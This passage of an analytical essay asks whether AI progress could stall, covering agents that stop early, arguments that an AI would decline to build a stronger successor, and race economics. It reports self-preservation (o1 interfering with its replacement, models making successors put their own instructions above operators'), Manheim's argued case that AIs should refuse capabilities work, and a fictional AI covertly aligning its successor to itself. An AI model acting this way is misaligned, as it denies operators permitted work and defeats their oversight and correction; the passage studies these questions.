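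Agents seem less short of ideas when they can use a score to see which ones work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. The agents in Hu and colleagues' experiment also still had useful things to try when they declared themselves done, as their gains after the stop hook show. Habit therefore seems the best explanation for most early stops on tasks with a clear score, while a shortage of ideas matters more on open questions.

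An experiment could separate the three explanations better. When an agent says it has finished, researchers would ask it how likely another hour of work is to improve the result. They would then choose at random whether to tell it only to continue, show it how much better other agents had done, or give it a promising idea.

- If the cause is habit, the agent will often expect further gains but stop anyway, and telling it to continue will be enough.
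- If the cause is misjudgement, the agent will expect no gains, and learning how much better others have done will lead it to find some.
- If the cause is a shortage of ideas, only the agents that received an idea will improve much.

The agent has to be asked the question before it is told to continue, because that instruction may itself suggest that its work is unfinished. Neither AutoLab nor FrontierSWE recorded what happens when an agent that has stopped is made to continue.

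### Why the habit is unlikely to cause a lasting stall

Stopping early can delay research, but it seems unlikely to end AI progress. The people who want the result can add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to keep working. If the agent ignores it, as Fable often did, they can use a stop hook or restart the agent automatically. None of this requires the agent to want a better result for its own sake.

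Developers may also be able to train agents not to stop early. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished within 5% of the requested time in 39% of runs, and its newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 63%. For early stopping to cause a lasting stall, agents would have to keep quitting despite such training and any loop built to keep them working, or their owners would have to stop caring about the unfinished work.

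Astra's habit of sleeping until the time is up is harder to deal with, because a loop that only checks whether the agent is running won't detect it. Measuring results lets the loop detect the problem and start a fresh attempt. If fresh attempts don't find improvements either, the obstacle is then what Chalmers called structural, and telling the agent to continue won't remove it.

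## Gans and Salib: an AI that declines to build a stronger successor

Research agents that stop early have no reason to avoid continuing, so restarting them often helps. But an AI might also have a reason not to build a better system. If its successor were stronger and had different goals, it could take resources the original AI needed. People who worry about advanced AI see this danger in the machines humans build, and the economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that an AI could face it too. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) used the idea to predict that AI progress would plateau near the human level.

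### Gans's jungle economy

Gans asked whether an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would really seize everything on Earth to make them. He used a model that economists call the jungle, in which strength takes the place of trade. An agent can take everything that any weaker agent owns. People's strengths run from 0 to 1, and f(s) is the amount of resources that people of strength s have. The AI starts with no resources and a strength of 0, but it can acquire strength s at a cost c(s). If it stops at strength y, it has taken the resources of everyone weaker than that, which leaves it with

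∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

to spend on paperclips. It gains from more strength as long as f(y) is greater than c′(y), the rate at which the cost rises. Suppose, for illustration, that people's resources add up to 1 and everyone has the same amount, so f(s) = 1. If c(s) = s²/4, every increase is worth its cost. The AI takes everything and has three quarters of it left after its expenses. If c(s) = s², the AI stops at a strength of 1/2, and the stronger half of humanity keeps what it has.

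Gans then asked how an AI would acquire strength. He assumed that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, because specialists learn better and faster. He also assumed that gaining strength takes an AI that specialises in gaining strength. A paperclip AI that wanted the world's steel would therefore have to switch on a separate power-seeking AI. That could create a control problem, in which an agent loses its resources to an AI it has switched on. Gans gave three conditions for this:

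- The new AI and the agent that switches it on want different things.
- The new AI wants more resources than that agent and everyone weaker have between them.
- The new AI is stronger than that agent.

The power-seeking AI meets all three. It values only power, so it would use everything it took to become stronger and pass nothing on. The paperclip AI, with a strength of 0, would lose its resources and make no paperclips. It can make at least some without the power-seeking AI, so it never switches that AI on. Gans concluded that the paperclip AI would have to get its steel by voluntary trade, which can't leave people worse off.

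The AI's power over others stops growing, but research continues because the paperclip AI still switches on research AIs. A research AI has no strength in the model, so its maker can withhold resources from it, and it has the same reason as its maker not to switch on a power-seeking AI.

Even that limited result depends on Gans's assumptions:

- If the paperclip AI could specify its successor's goal exactly, it could build an AI that gathers resources, hands them over and stops. Gans doubted this would work, for a reason much like Bostrom's point about endless recounts. The successor could never be sure that its maker needed no more power, so it would stay switched on and keep gathering power with resources that its maker wanted for paperclips.
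- If an AI could improve itself as a single system and keep its original goal, it would not need an independent specialist. It could gather power safely and might again take everything. Gans left open whether this is possible and urged researchers to concentrate on it.
- If research skill also brought strength, switching on a research AI would be dangerous too. This would make Gans's result a real stall. It seems a realistic worry, since an AI able to design its successor would probably also be good at breaking into computers.

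Salib objected that Gans had assumed too much, in particular that an AI can improve only through narrower AIs and that such an AI can't solve the control problem. Salib's argument also covers an AI that trains a more capable general successor, copies itself or rewrites its own code.

### Why copying the goal is not enough

Alignment means getting an AI to want what its maker wants. Salib argued that this is about as hard for an AI as for people, although an AI seems to have an advantage because it may be able to read and copy its own objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training.

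Suppose AI1 makes paperclips and considers building AI2, a system that would make them faster. AI1 could give AI2 a copy of its objective function. But such functions normally reward a system for what it does itself, because a system that scored points whenever anyone made a paperclip would learn very little. Each AI would therefore be rewarded only for its own paperclips, so the two would compete for the same steel, and AI2 would be better at getting it. Exact copies of AI1 would compete in the same way if their goals referred to themselves. Salib added that large groups, such as companies and governments, often act against the goals of their members.

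AI1 could instead connect both systems to one shared score, so that every paperclip counts for both. That would end the competition, but AI2 might still learn the wrong goal in training, as the key-collecting agent did. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Perhaps AI1 earned its rewards by bending metal and came to value bending for its own sake. AI2, trained on the same score, might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. AI2 would then score higher, but this would be a disaster for AI1, which values bending.

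Salib compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, but people came to want food and sex, and learning about evolution hasn't changed that. He doubted that many people would give up the goal of not starving in exchange for descendants who were 20% more fertile.

He gave three reasons to expect misgeneralisation in highly capable systems:

- Many different goals earn reward in training, so a system will probably come upon one of the unintended ones first and then build on it.
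- A concrete goal is easier to plan for than an abstract one.
- Developers discard systems that they catch tampering with the score, which removes some of the systems that care about the score itself.

AI1 would therefore have to give AI2 the goal that AI1 actually has, and it may be unable to. A learned goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody can fully interpret, unlike an objective function, which is readable code. AI1 would face the same problem if it rewrote its own code, because the resulting system might also have a different goal.

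Some writers on AI forums go further and argue that nobody can encode values into something smarter than themselves. A smarter system can hide what it wants or get around any mechanism meant to protect its old values. Small changes can also add up unnoticed, just as mutations accumulated until mammals no longer valued most of what fish valued. An AI that can't preserve its values may lose its motive to improve, although competition with other AIs might give it a new one.

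The comparison with evolution is weak because fish did not try to preserve their values in their descendants. An AI may also be able to shape and test its successor's goals before the successor is smart enough to hide them. But small errors accumulate. If each generation has a 90% chance of passing on its goal intact, the goal has about a 35% chance of surviving ten generations, compared with about 90% if each generation has a 99% chance.

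### How sure the AI would have to be

An AI doesn't need certainty to go ahead. Suppose it can achieve 1 unit of what it wants by itself and g units through a successor that shares its goal, but nothing if the successor wants something else. If p is the probability that the successor shares its goal, building one is worth p × g on average. The AI should therefore build it if

p > 1/g.

A successor that would double the AI's achievements is worth building if it is more than 50% likely to share the goal. One that would multiply them by 1,000 is worth building if that chance is more than 1 in 1,000. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might therefore accept a very unreliable successor, but an AI that needs only a million, and is sure it can make them itself, has nothing to gain from building one. The argument that AIs will fear their successors is therefore stronger for modest goals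 than for unlimited ones, although people who expect an explosion usually do so because they assume unlimited goals.

Waiting may be better than either building now or never building. If ten years of research would raise p from 50% to 90%, and the AI would lose little by waiting, it should do the research first. Salib predicted this kind of pause. But waiting makes sense only if the AI will still be around in ten years. If its owners will replace it next year, it may achieve almost nothing by declining, and even a successor it has doubts about could be worth building.

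### Six possible orders

In Salib's view, whether an AI pauses depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system. He considered all six orders in which an AI could acquire them.

| Order of the three abilities | What the AI does | When Salib would expect this order |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, awareness of risk, alignment | Improves itself, then pauses when it sees the risk | If AI could improve itself by accident |
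| Improvement, alignment, awareness of risk | Improves itself without pausing | If alignment happened without anyone trying |
| Awareness of risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it has solved alignment | On present evidence |
| Awareness of risk, alignment, improvement | Improves itself once it can | If alignment were easier than improving AI |
| Alignment, awareness of risk, improvement | Improves itself once it can | If alignment were the easiest of the three |
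| Alignment, improvement, awareness of risk | Improves itself once it can | If alignment were the easiest of the three |

Fear keeps an AI from improving itself only if it can recognize the risk and build a better system before it can align one. Salib expected these abilities to appear in order of difficulty, with awareness of the risk first and alignment last. An AI has to know what could go wrong before it can align a successor, so awareness should come before alignment. To improve itself deliberately, it has to know that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them in unexpected ways. That knowledge is nearly enough to see the risk, but self-improvement also takes advanced skill in machine learning, so awareness should come first. Alignment should come last because aligned AIs are a rare kind of capable AI, and a search for one will probably turn up many unaligned ones first.

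He found the same order among people. Most can understand why a powerful AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could also explain the risk, including the risk one AI poses to another, but didn't yet seem very good at AI research.

From this Salib drew what he called a concrete near-term prediction. When AIs reach roughly the level of an average human, progress will plateau until somebody solves alignment, "at least if the AIs have any say". He thought this would be good news, because people would have a fair chance of solving alignment before the AIs did. He was somewhat reassured even by the dangerous-looking scenarios in which AIs were likely to solve alignment before they could improve themselves. In that case, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they should solve alignment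 soon too.

### Improvements an AI could trust

Many improvements carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. Critics of Salib's argument point out that people take medication, practise skills and use calculators without becoming somebody else. An AI could similarly add memory, gather better information about the world, or train narrow systems to use as tools. It could run copies of itself and delete them after each task, so that their goals have little time to change. It could keep a backup to undo any change that went wrong. But a backup works only if something other than the altered system decides when to restore it, because a system with new goals will have a motive to keep them.

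Salib accepted that better hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, but said an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get it, which would give people time to notice. He also thought that speed alone could change what a system wants, because a human mind running thousands of times faster would find ordinary conversation unbearably slow. But an impatient mind may still have the same ultimate goals. And no AI needs to build a factory if its owners buy it more chips every year, so Salib's argument gives little reason to expect improvement through hardware to stop.

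One reader of David Manheim's essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that safe improvements can take an AI far above the human level. An AI as good as a top human researcher could study its own program and the process that trained it. It might choose new material to learn from, or make many small changes and check each one. This would be slower than building whatever worked best, and a less careful rival might overtake it, but the reader guesses that a lead of a few months would be enough. If so, fear of successors would change how AIs improve but would not stop them from improving.

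An AI with a simple, explicit goal could more easily build a successor that shares it. If the goal is a written formula that counts all paperclips, whoever makes them, the AI can give its successor the same formula without creating a competitor. This works if the successor is a program that searches for the actions that score highest on the formula. A successor trained by reward could still learn to value casting instead. Today's leading models are trained networks, so Salib's argument fits them better than it would fit a hand-written program.

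An AI might also not care what its successors want. Fear would hold it back only if it had goals that extend beyond its present task and that a successor could frustrate. Salib's AI1 fears AI2 because AI1 cares what happens to the world's metal after it has built AI2. A system that cares only about completing its present task has no such concern, and if that task is to build a better system, a successor with strange goals may still count as a success. Some AIs might even value progress for its own sake.

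### An AI that solves alignment for itself

In *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario of rapid AI progress, an AI faces Salib's problem and finds a way past it. In one of the scenario's two endings, a company has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, design its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4's goals differ from the ones the company intended, and it wants Agent-5 to serve its own goals instead. Like people, Agent-4 has many conflicting drives and can't say which of them are its real goals.

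Agent-4 postpones that question. It builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, so that Agent-4 can go on growing in whatever way it turns out to want. This spares it from having to copy its tangled values into Agent-5, but it still has to make sure that Agent-5 acquires the goal. In the story, all this takes about a month. Agent-4 works as 300,000 copies at 60 times human speed, and it comes to understand its own network well enough to rewrite much of it as readable code.

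Gatlen, in *AI-2027 Response*, doubts that Agent-4 would be so eager. He puts the chance of solving alignment well enough in a month at 7.4%, and the chance that Agent-4 would believe it had done so at 21.3%. If it didn't believe so, he gives a 58.2% chance that it would delay its successor by three months or more. The last two figures imply about a 46% chance of such a delay. Gatlen makes clear that his figures are intuitive guesses, so the decimal places mean little.

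Gatlen's estimates also imply at least a 14% chance that Agent-4 would wrongly think it had solved the problem and go ahead. An AI that is aware of the risk might therefore still not pause, because it can be overconfident about its own alignment methods, as people can. Even if Agent-4 holds back, Gatlen expects a rival's progress to force it to build Agent-5 eventually. He predicts a delay of months, which would not amount to a lasting plateau.

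### Whether one willing AI is enough

Fear would have to restrain nearly every AI able to build a successor. As Chalmers noted, one willing AI might be enough if it came first, but existing AIs might be able to control one that came later. If each capable AI independently had a 10% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one was willing would be 41% among five AIs and more than 99% among 50.

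Salib answered that AIs could agree not to improve. They might prove their intentions by showing each other their code, and exact copies could predict one another's choices. There would also be few of them at first, and the first would need to coordinate only with itself. He suggested that AI development may be a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. That is easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by breaking the agreement whatever the others do. He acknowledged that people would probably keep making capable AIs, which could break up any agreement, and he thought the AIs might try to hinder human research too.

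AIs may find it hard to trust such an agreement. Gatlen, writing about two AIs that try to build a joint successor, notes that the weaker one can't easily tell whether the stronger is deceiving it, and that no third party is powerful enough to enforce a deal. An agreement not to build a successor would face the same difficulties. In Salib's argument, AI1 fears AI2 because it can't read learned goals in a network's parameters, and for the same reason it couldn't read a rival's intentions. AIs that could read each other well enough to trust an agreement would also have solved much of the problem that made them want one.

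People also influence which AIs are willing to work on a successor. A company whose model refuses can retrain it or use another model, so a willing AI doesn't have to appear by chance.

### The plateau and the progress of 2026

AI systems have continued to improve through 2026, with no plateau near the human level. Hao and Ho (2026) note in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* that models increasingly help build their successors by generating training data, evaluating versions of the new model and steering its training.

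This doesn't refute Salib's prediction, because he made it conditional on AIs having a say, and they have very little. Anthropic's models, for example, can comment on their successors but can't veto them. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to interviewing models before retirement and recording any preferences they have about future models. But it doesn't currently commit to acting on those preferences, according to a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues acknowledge that several Claude models contributed to *Claude's constitution*, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. When Anthropic released the document in January 2026, it explained that the text also asks current models not to undermine appropriate human oversight.

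One part of Salib's argument is easier to check. He expected an AI capable of improving AI to decline if it understood the risk and hadn't solved alignment. He counted GPT-4's ability to explain the risk as evidence that AIs would understand it early. By that standard, today's leading models understand the risk, and alignment remains unsolved, but they generally do AI research when asked.

Salib could reply that these models are not yet the agents he had in mind. He excluded tool-like systems that people use to improve AI and that lack even a basic model of their own goals, though he called such systems a serious danger. Current models don't fit this description well, because they can discuss their own goals at length. It seems more likely that they understand the risk but have no strong goal that a successor would threaten, or that training has made them willing to help anyway. In either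 case, understanding the risk isn't enough to cause a pause.

### A proposal that AIs should refuse

Manheim addresses his essay largely to near-future AI systems and urges them to refuse work that makes AI more capable. He argues that an AI which helps build a more advanced one is building its own replacement rather than improving itself, and that the company will discard it as soon as the replacement is ready. The company will also try to give the new system whatever goals suit the company, and will probably fail, so the old system has little reason to expect its successor to share its values. He concludes that systems that can choose their own research should do only work that mainly serves safety.

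He doubts that this will change much. Current systems have limited autonomy, and a company can punish refusals or try again until a system complies. AIs may also fail to coordinate, as people have. One reader points out that an AI might reason as companies do and conclude that if it refuses, another company's AI will go ahead. Another objects that the argument works only if alignment is nearly impossible, since a machine slightly smarter than people might solve it. Manheim replies that if such a machine solves alignment instead of doing the capabilities research it was told to do, his argument will have succeeded.

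Some readers had seen similar refusals in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In one, all the AIs had goals that conflicted with human ones, and they refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't think they could control the result. In another, an American AI stopped contributing to more capable systems until people it trusted were in charge. These exercises show that people playing AIs find Salib's reasoning natural. They are weak evidence about what trained models would do, and one participant called their own exercise unrealistic.

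### How current models respond to being replaced

*Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes a statement that Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed generally neutral sentiments about its retirement when Anthropic interviewed it in a trial of its new process for retiring models. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 as the first model to go through the full process, expressed hope that lessons from its use would help create more capable and ethical systems. Neither model expressed fear of its successors, but an interview with the company that trained them may bring out the attitudes it trained them to have.

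In some experiments, models have resisted replacement. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* describes one in which OpenAI's o1 had a strong goal and found messages suggesting that its developers would soon replace it. The model interfered with its replacement in about 2% of tests. The researchers had designed the situation to provoke such behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

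Hao and Ho tested whether a model's attitude depends on what it takes itself to be. They trained five versions of each of five open models on short dialogues about identity. Each version learned a different meaning of "I": the model's weights (its trained parameters), the running process, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or value judgments. Hao and Ho then gave the models a scenario in which the model had developed a more capable successor and would retire once the successor was in use. The model could train the successor as its own continuation, make it put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or have it follow the operator.

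| What the model identified with | Made the successor its continuation | Put its own instructions above the operator's | Had the successor follow the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added identity | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Its running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

The models without an added identity look indifferent to what their successors want, but their answers to another question suggest otherwise. Hao and Ho told each model that it was the last holder of whatever it identified with, and that it could either pass this on to its successor or replace it with something else. When asked about their preferences, the models with no added identity passed them on in about 98% of answers. The question had no option to let the operator decide, so these models may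 favour their own preferences when they have to choose, yet readily defer to an operator when they can.

The identity training also changed how the models answered questions about being replaced. Models trained to identify with their preferences approved their own shutdown in 84% of answers if an identical system would take over, but in 13% if an unrelated one would. For models without added training, the figures were 47% and 58%. Salib's argument implies a difference of this kind, since an AI that cares about its goals should object to a successor that doesn't share them. However, the questions were hypothetical and multiple-choice, and no model had real power over a successor.

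The models that cared most about continuing often used their influence to make the successor like themselves. This behavior fits *AI 2027* better than it fits a plateau. But none of the options let a model refuse to build the successor, or wait until it knew how to pass on its preferences. Salib's prediction is about models that have both of those options and know that the successor may not share their goals.

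## The race between AI companies: what happens to progress if competition ends

People at AI companies decide whether to build a better AI system, and much of their motive comes from competition. If one company won the race, its managers might lose interest in better AI even though their systems were still just as able to build it.

### Who supplies the motive now

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how much work the company delegates to its Claude models. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

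By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises newer figures, which OpenAI issued in November. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours, though researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent time a day. That spending gives an idea of how much the company wants the work done.

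Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own but at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. Claude produced some of the ratings behind these figures. The Rundown AI also reports an outside estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

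People still decide what this work is for. At OpenAI, they set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the company's agents produced. Even in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where agents outperformed human researchers, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

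Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose a better next step than its researchers. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and set off on a detour, and showed the models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier, the figure was 51%. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

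OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to delegate more work to AI. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It hopes this system will make advanced intelligence cheaper, help solve alignment and strengthen defences against dangerous AI, but says these benefits don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

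A system can advance these plans without any wish to improve. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. People supply the goal, the score and the computers, and they will do so again for the next model. Boyden's Marvin could also do this job, as long as he did what people asked and his boredom didn't spoil the results.

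Keeping people in charge of the goals, however, limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose choosing directions takes 5% of the time spent on research and AI does the rest instantly. Research then goes only 20 times faster, because people still take as long as before to choose directions. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to let AI choose the goals as well. If it does, the AI's own motives start to matter, as does whether it sees any point in the work, games its score or fears its successor.

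### What opponents add

Competition can push programs to improve even if nothing in them aims at improvement. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were hidden and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the reverse. The agents received no reward for using the objects.

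After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to climb over the barricade with a ramp, but the hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to put the ramps out of reach first. By 380 million games, the seekers had discovered a quirk of the simulated physics that let them stand on a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

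The reward stayed the same throughout, but each side's progress gave the other a new problem. This progress ended once the hiders had locked everything and left the seekers nothing to climb on, and the paper reports no later strategy. Practice at hide-and-seek helped the agents with only three of the five new tasks the researchers gave them.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of fixed and changing opponents. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The study used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash each other. A program scores for every moment it survives, and scores more as its opponents drop out. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the programs and repeatedly revised them. The software kept the best program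 of each behavioural type so that unusual approaches had time to develop.

In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved each program against one fixed opponent. For each of 294 programs written by people, they spent 1,000 rounds revising a program to beat it. For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved program won or tied. But a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the human programs on average, because it had mostly learned the weaknesses of its own opponent.

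The second experiment started with one program, evolved a second to beat it, then a third to beat both, and so on. Across 96 runs, the programs became steadily better against programs written by humans that they had not faced before. One of the best beat or tied 84.5% of them. When each new program had to beat only its immediate predecessor, the runs often cycled, as in rock-paper-scissors. Including up to ten earlier champions reduced these cycles by 77%.

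The later programs had been revised more, since each round could start from earlier champions, so the changing opponents may not explain the whole gain. Rivalry kept progress going in this experiment, but progress slowed. The programs' behaviour changed less and less from round to round, partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of the growing field.

GPT-4.1 mini had no stake in these battles and did not itself improve. It revised programs on request, and results against opponents determined which revisions were worth keeping. An AI company without rivals might keep raising its score on a fixed benchmark while its models improved at nothing else. But new problems can also come from other sources, such as customers, scientists or hackers, so a company needs rivals for this purpose only if it has run out of other difficult things to try.

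### What a monopolist gains from a better product

A company also has to pay for improvements, and a monopolist may be less willing to do so. Part of what it earns from a better product merely replaces what it was already earning from the old one, as the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

Suppose one company sells the only advanced AI model and makes a profit of $100 billion a year. A better model would earn its only seller $150 billion a year, before development costs. The monopolist would therefore gain $50 billion a year, while a newcomer that displaced the monopolist would gain the full $150 billion. If developing the better model costs the equivalent of $80 billion a year, only the newcomer will build it.

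This changes if the monopolist expects a newcomer. It will then either earn $150 billion with the better model or lose its market, so the better model is worth the full $150 billion to the monopolist too. Gilbert and Newbery's *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) showed that a monopolist under threat can have more reason to innovate than the newcomer, because the two companies would earn less in total by competing than the monopolist earns alone. So a single dominant AI company might keep improving its models as long as it believed somebody could catch up.

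More competition doesn't always mean more innovation, though. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found that British companies from 1973 to 1994 produced the most patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, in industries with moderate competition. The paper's explanation depends on whether the companies in an industry are level or one is ahead.

To continue the example, suppose two companies have equally good models. If competition between them is mild, each makes $40 billion a year. If it is fierce, they cut their prices until each makes $10 billion. If one company pulls ahead, it makes $100 billion and the other makes nothing.

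| Gain per year from a better model | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| A level company pulls ahead | $60 billion | $90 billion |
| A company that is behind draws level | $40 billion | $10 billion |

Fierce competition gives companies with equal technology more reason to innovate, because innovating lets them escape it. But it discourages a company that has fallen behind, because catching up would only bring it into a price war. When competition is mild, companies in most industries have equal technology, so a little more competition increases innovation. When competition is already fierce, one company soon pulls ahead in most industries, and the discouraging effect on the others matters more. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the leader doesn't make up for this by innovating, because if it moved further ahead, its rival could immediately copy the technology it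 left behind, and its lead would be no larger.

The pattern may not be universal. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data. The assumption that leaders stop innovating also fits AI poorly. If a better model speeds up work on the next one, as METR's estimate suggests, a leader may be able to extend its lead faster than others can copy its old models. That would give it a reason to keep innovating that Aghion's leaders lack.

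Several AI companies now have models of similar strength, and competition gives companies the strongest motive to improve when they are this close. In this framework, progress is most at risk if one company gets so far ahead that the others stop investing, and the leader then has no need to hurry.

### Why a winner might continue

In Arrow's argument, even a secure monopolist has some motive to improve. The monopolist in the example will pay up to $50 billion a year for the better model. It won't develop the model at a cost of $80 billion, but it would if AI agents did enough of the research to cut the cost to $40 billion. Delegating research to AI agents therefore makes progress less likely to stall for lack of competition, because it lowers the cost of improvements.

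The American telephone company AT&T, which had a near-monopoly for much of the twentieth century, showed both tendencies. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947. But *The Master Switch* (Wu, 2010) recounts that AT&T had earlier shelved a working answering machine from the same laboratory because it feared that people would use the telephone less if their calls could be recorded. A dominant AI company might likewise pay for a lot of research while holding back whatever threatened its main business.

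Security gives a winner another reason to keep improving its AI. A company or government that is ahead of every known competitor can't be certain that nobody is working in secret. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. So possible competition could affect the winner's behaviour long after the last known competitor had given up, just as Arrow's monopolist responds to a newcomer that may not exist.

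A singleton would have no rivals to worry about, so whether it kept improving AI would depend on its goals. If it wanted to cure every disease or understand physics, it would have as much use for better AI as before. But it could go more slowly. A company that spends ten years making its next system safe will lose its place to a rival, while a singleton would lose only the benefits of having the system sooner. Bostrom's reasons for a singleton to leave a technology undeveloped also apply here. For example, people whose power came from the current AI might see a better one as a threat to them.

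A world with one decision-maker also has no one to take over if that decision-maker loses interest. Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of giving up on better AI for good. If five developers decide independently, the chance that all of them give up is about 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 5 if there is only one developer. As with Eubanks's reproducing populations, having more developers helps less if a disaster or a new law would discourage them all at once.

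The end of competition alone is unlikely to remove the motive to improve AI. It would remove one reason to hurry, and it would leave no other developers to continue if the winner stopped. Progress would stall only if the winner also had no goal that better AI would serve, or saw the next system as a threat.

### Conitzer's game

Rivalry can also keep developers going when all of them would rather stop. Conitzer modelled this as a game between two players, such as companies or countries, who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gets a benefit of 1. Each start also does an expected damage of r to both players, whoever is responsible. The game is the same for both, so one player's payoffs are enough to describe it:

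| | The other player starts | The other player doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| You don't start | −r | 0 |

In both columns, you gain 1 − r by starting, so starting is better for you whenever r is below 1, whatever you expect the other player to do. But if both players start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is less than zero if r is above 1/2.

Conitzer works through three levels of risk, r. If r is 1/4, both players start and each gets 1/2, so what is good for each player is also good for both. If r is 3/4, both players still start, but each gets −1/2 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe the AI race. If r is 3/2, starting hurts whoever does it, so neither starts. Conitzer thought most people at an AI safety event he had recently attended would have put r much higher than 3/2. In this game, people who believe the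 risk is that high should expect even selfish developers to stop, if the developers agree about the risk.

The result depends on the assumption that two starts do twice as much damage as one. Conitzer also considered the opposite extreme, in which the second start adds nothing. This would be the case if self-improving AI either always destroys humanity or never does, and nobody knows which. A player who starts then gets 1 − r regardless of what the other does. With r at 3/2, the payoffs are:

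| | The other player starts | The other player doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| You start | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| You don't start | −3/2 | 0 |

You do better by matching the other player. If they start, the damage will happen anyway, so you may as well have the benefit. Both starting and both holding back are equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone. This makes it a stag hunt, the kind of game that Salib thought AIs might face if they tried to agree not to improve. If q is the probability that the other player starts, you lose 3/2 × q on average by holding back, so you should start if q is more than 1/3. Two players who would both prefer to stop can therefore go ahead because each sees a modest chance that the other will start.

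Conitzer compares AI companies to neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is flammable, one neighbour's candle is enough to burn it down. Someone who lived there alone would never light one. But if one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the other can't save the house by going without. He suggests the neighbours could have got into this situation gradually, by lighting small candles for years until one day the shop had only large ones. AI companies may likewise expect each other to continue because they always have.

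Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between these extremes. The middle row below shows the result of the same calculation if the second start does half as much damage as the first.

| Damage from a second start | Both start and both gain | Prisoner's dilemma | Two equilibria | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | r below 1/2 | r from 1/2 to 1 | Never | r above 1 |
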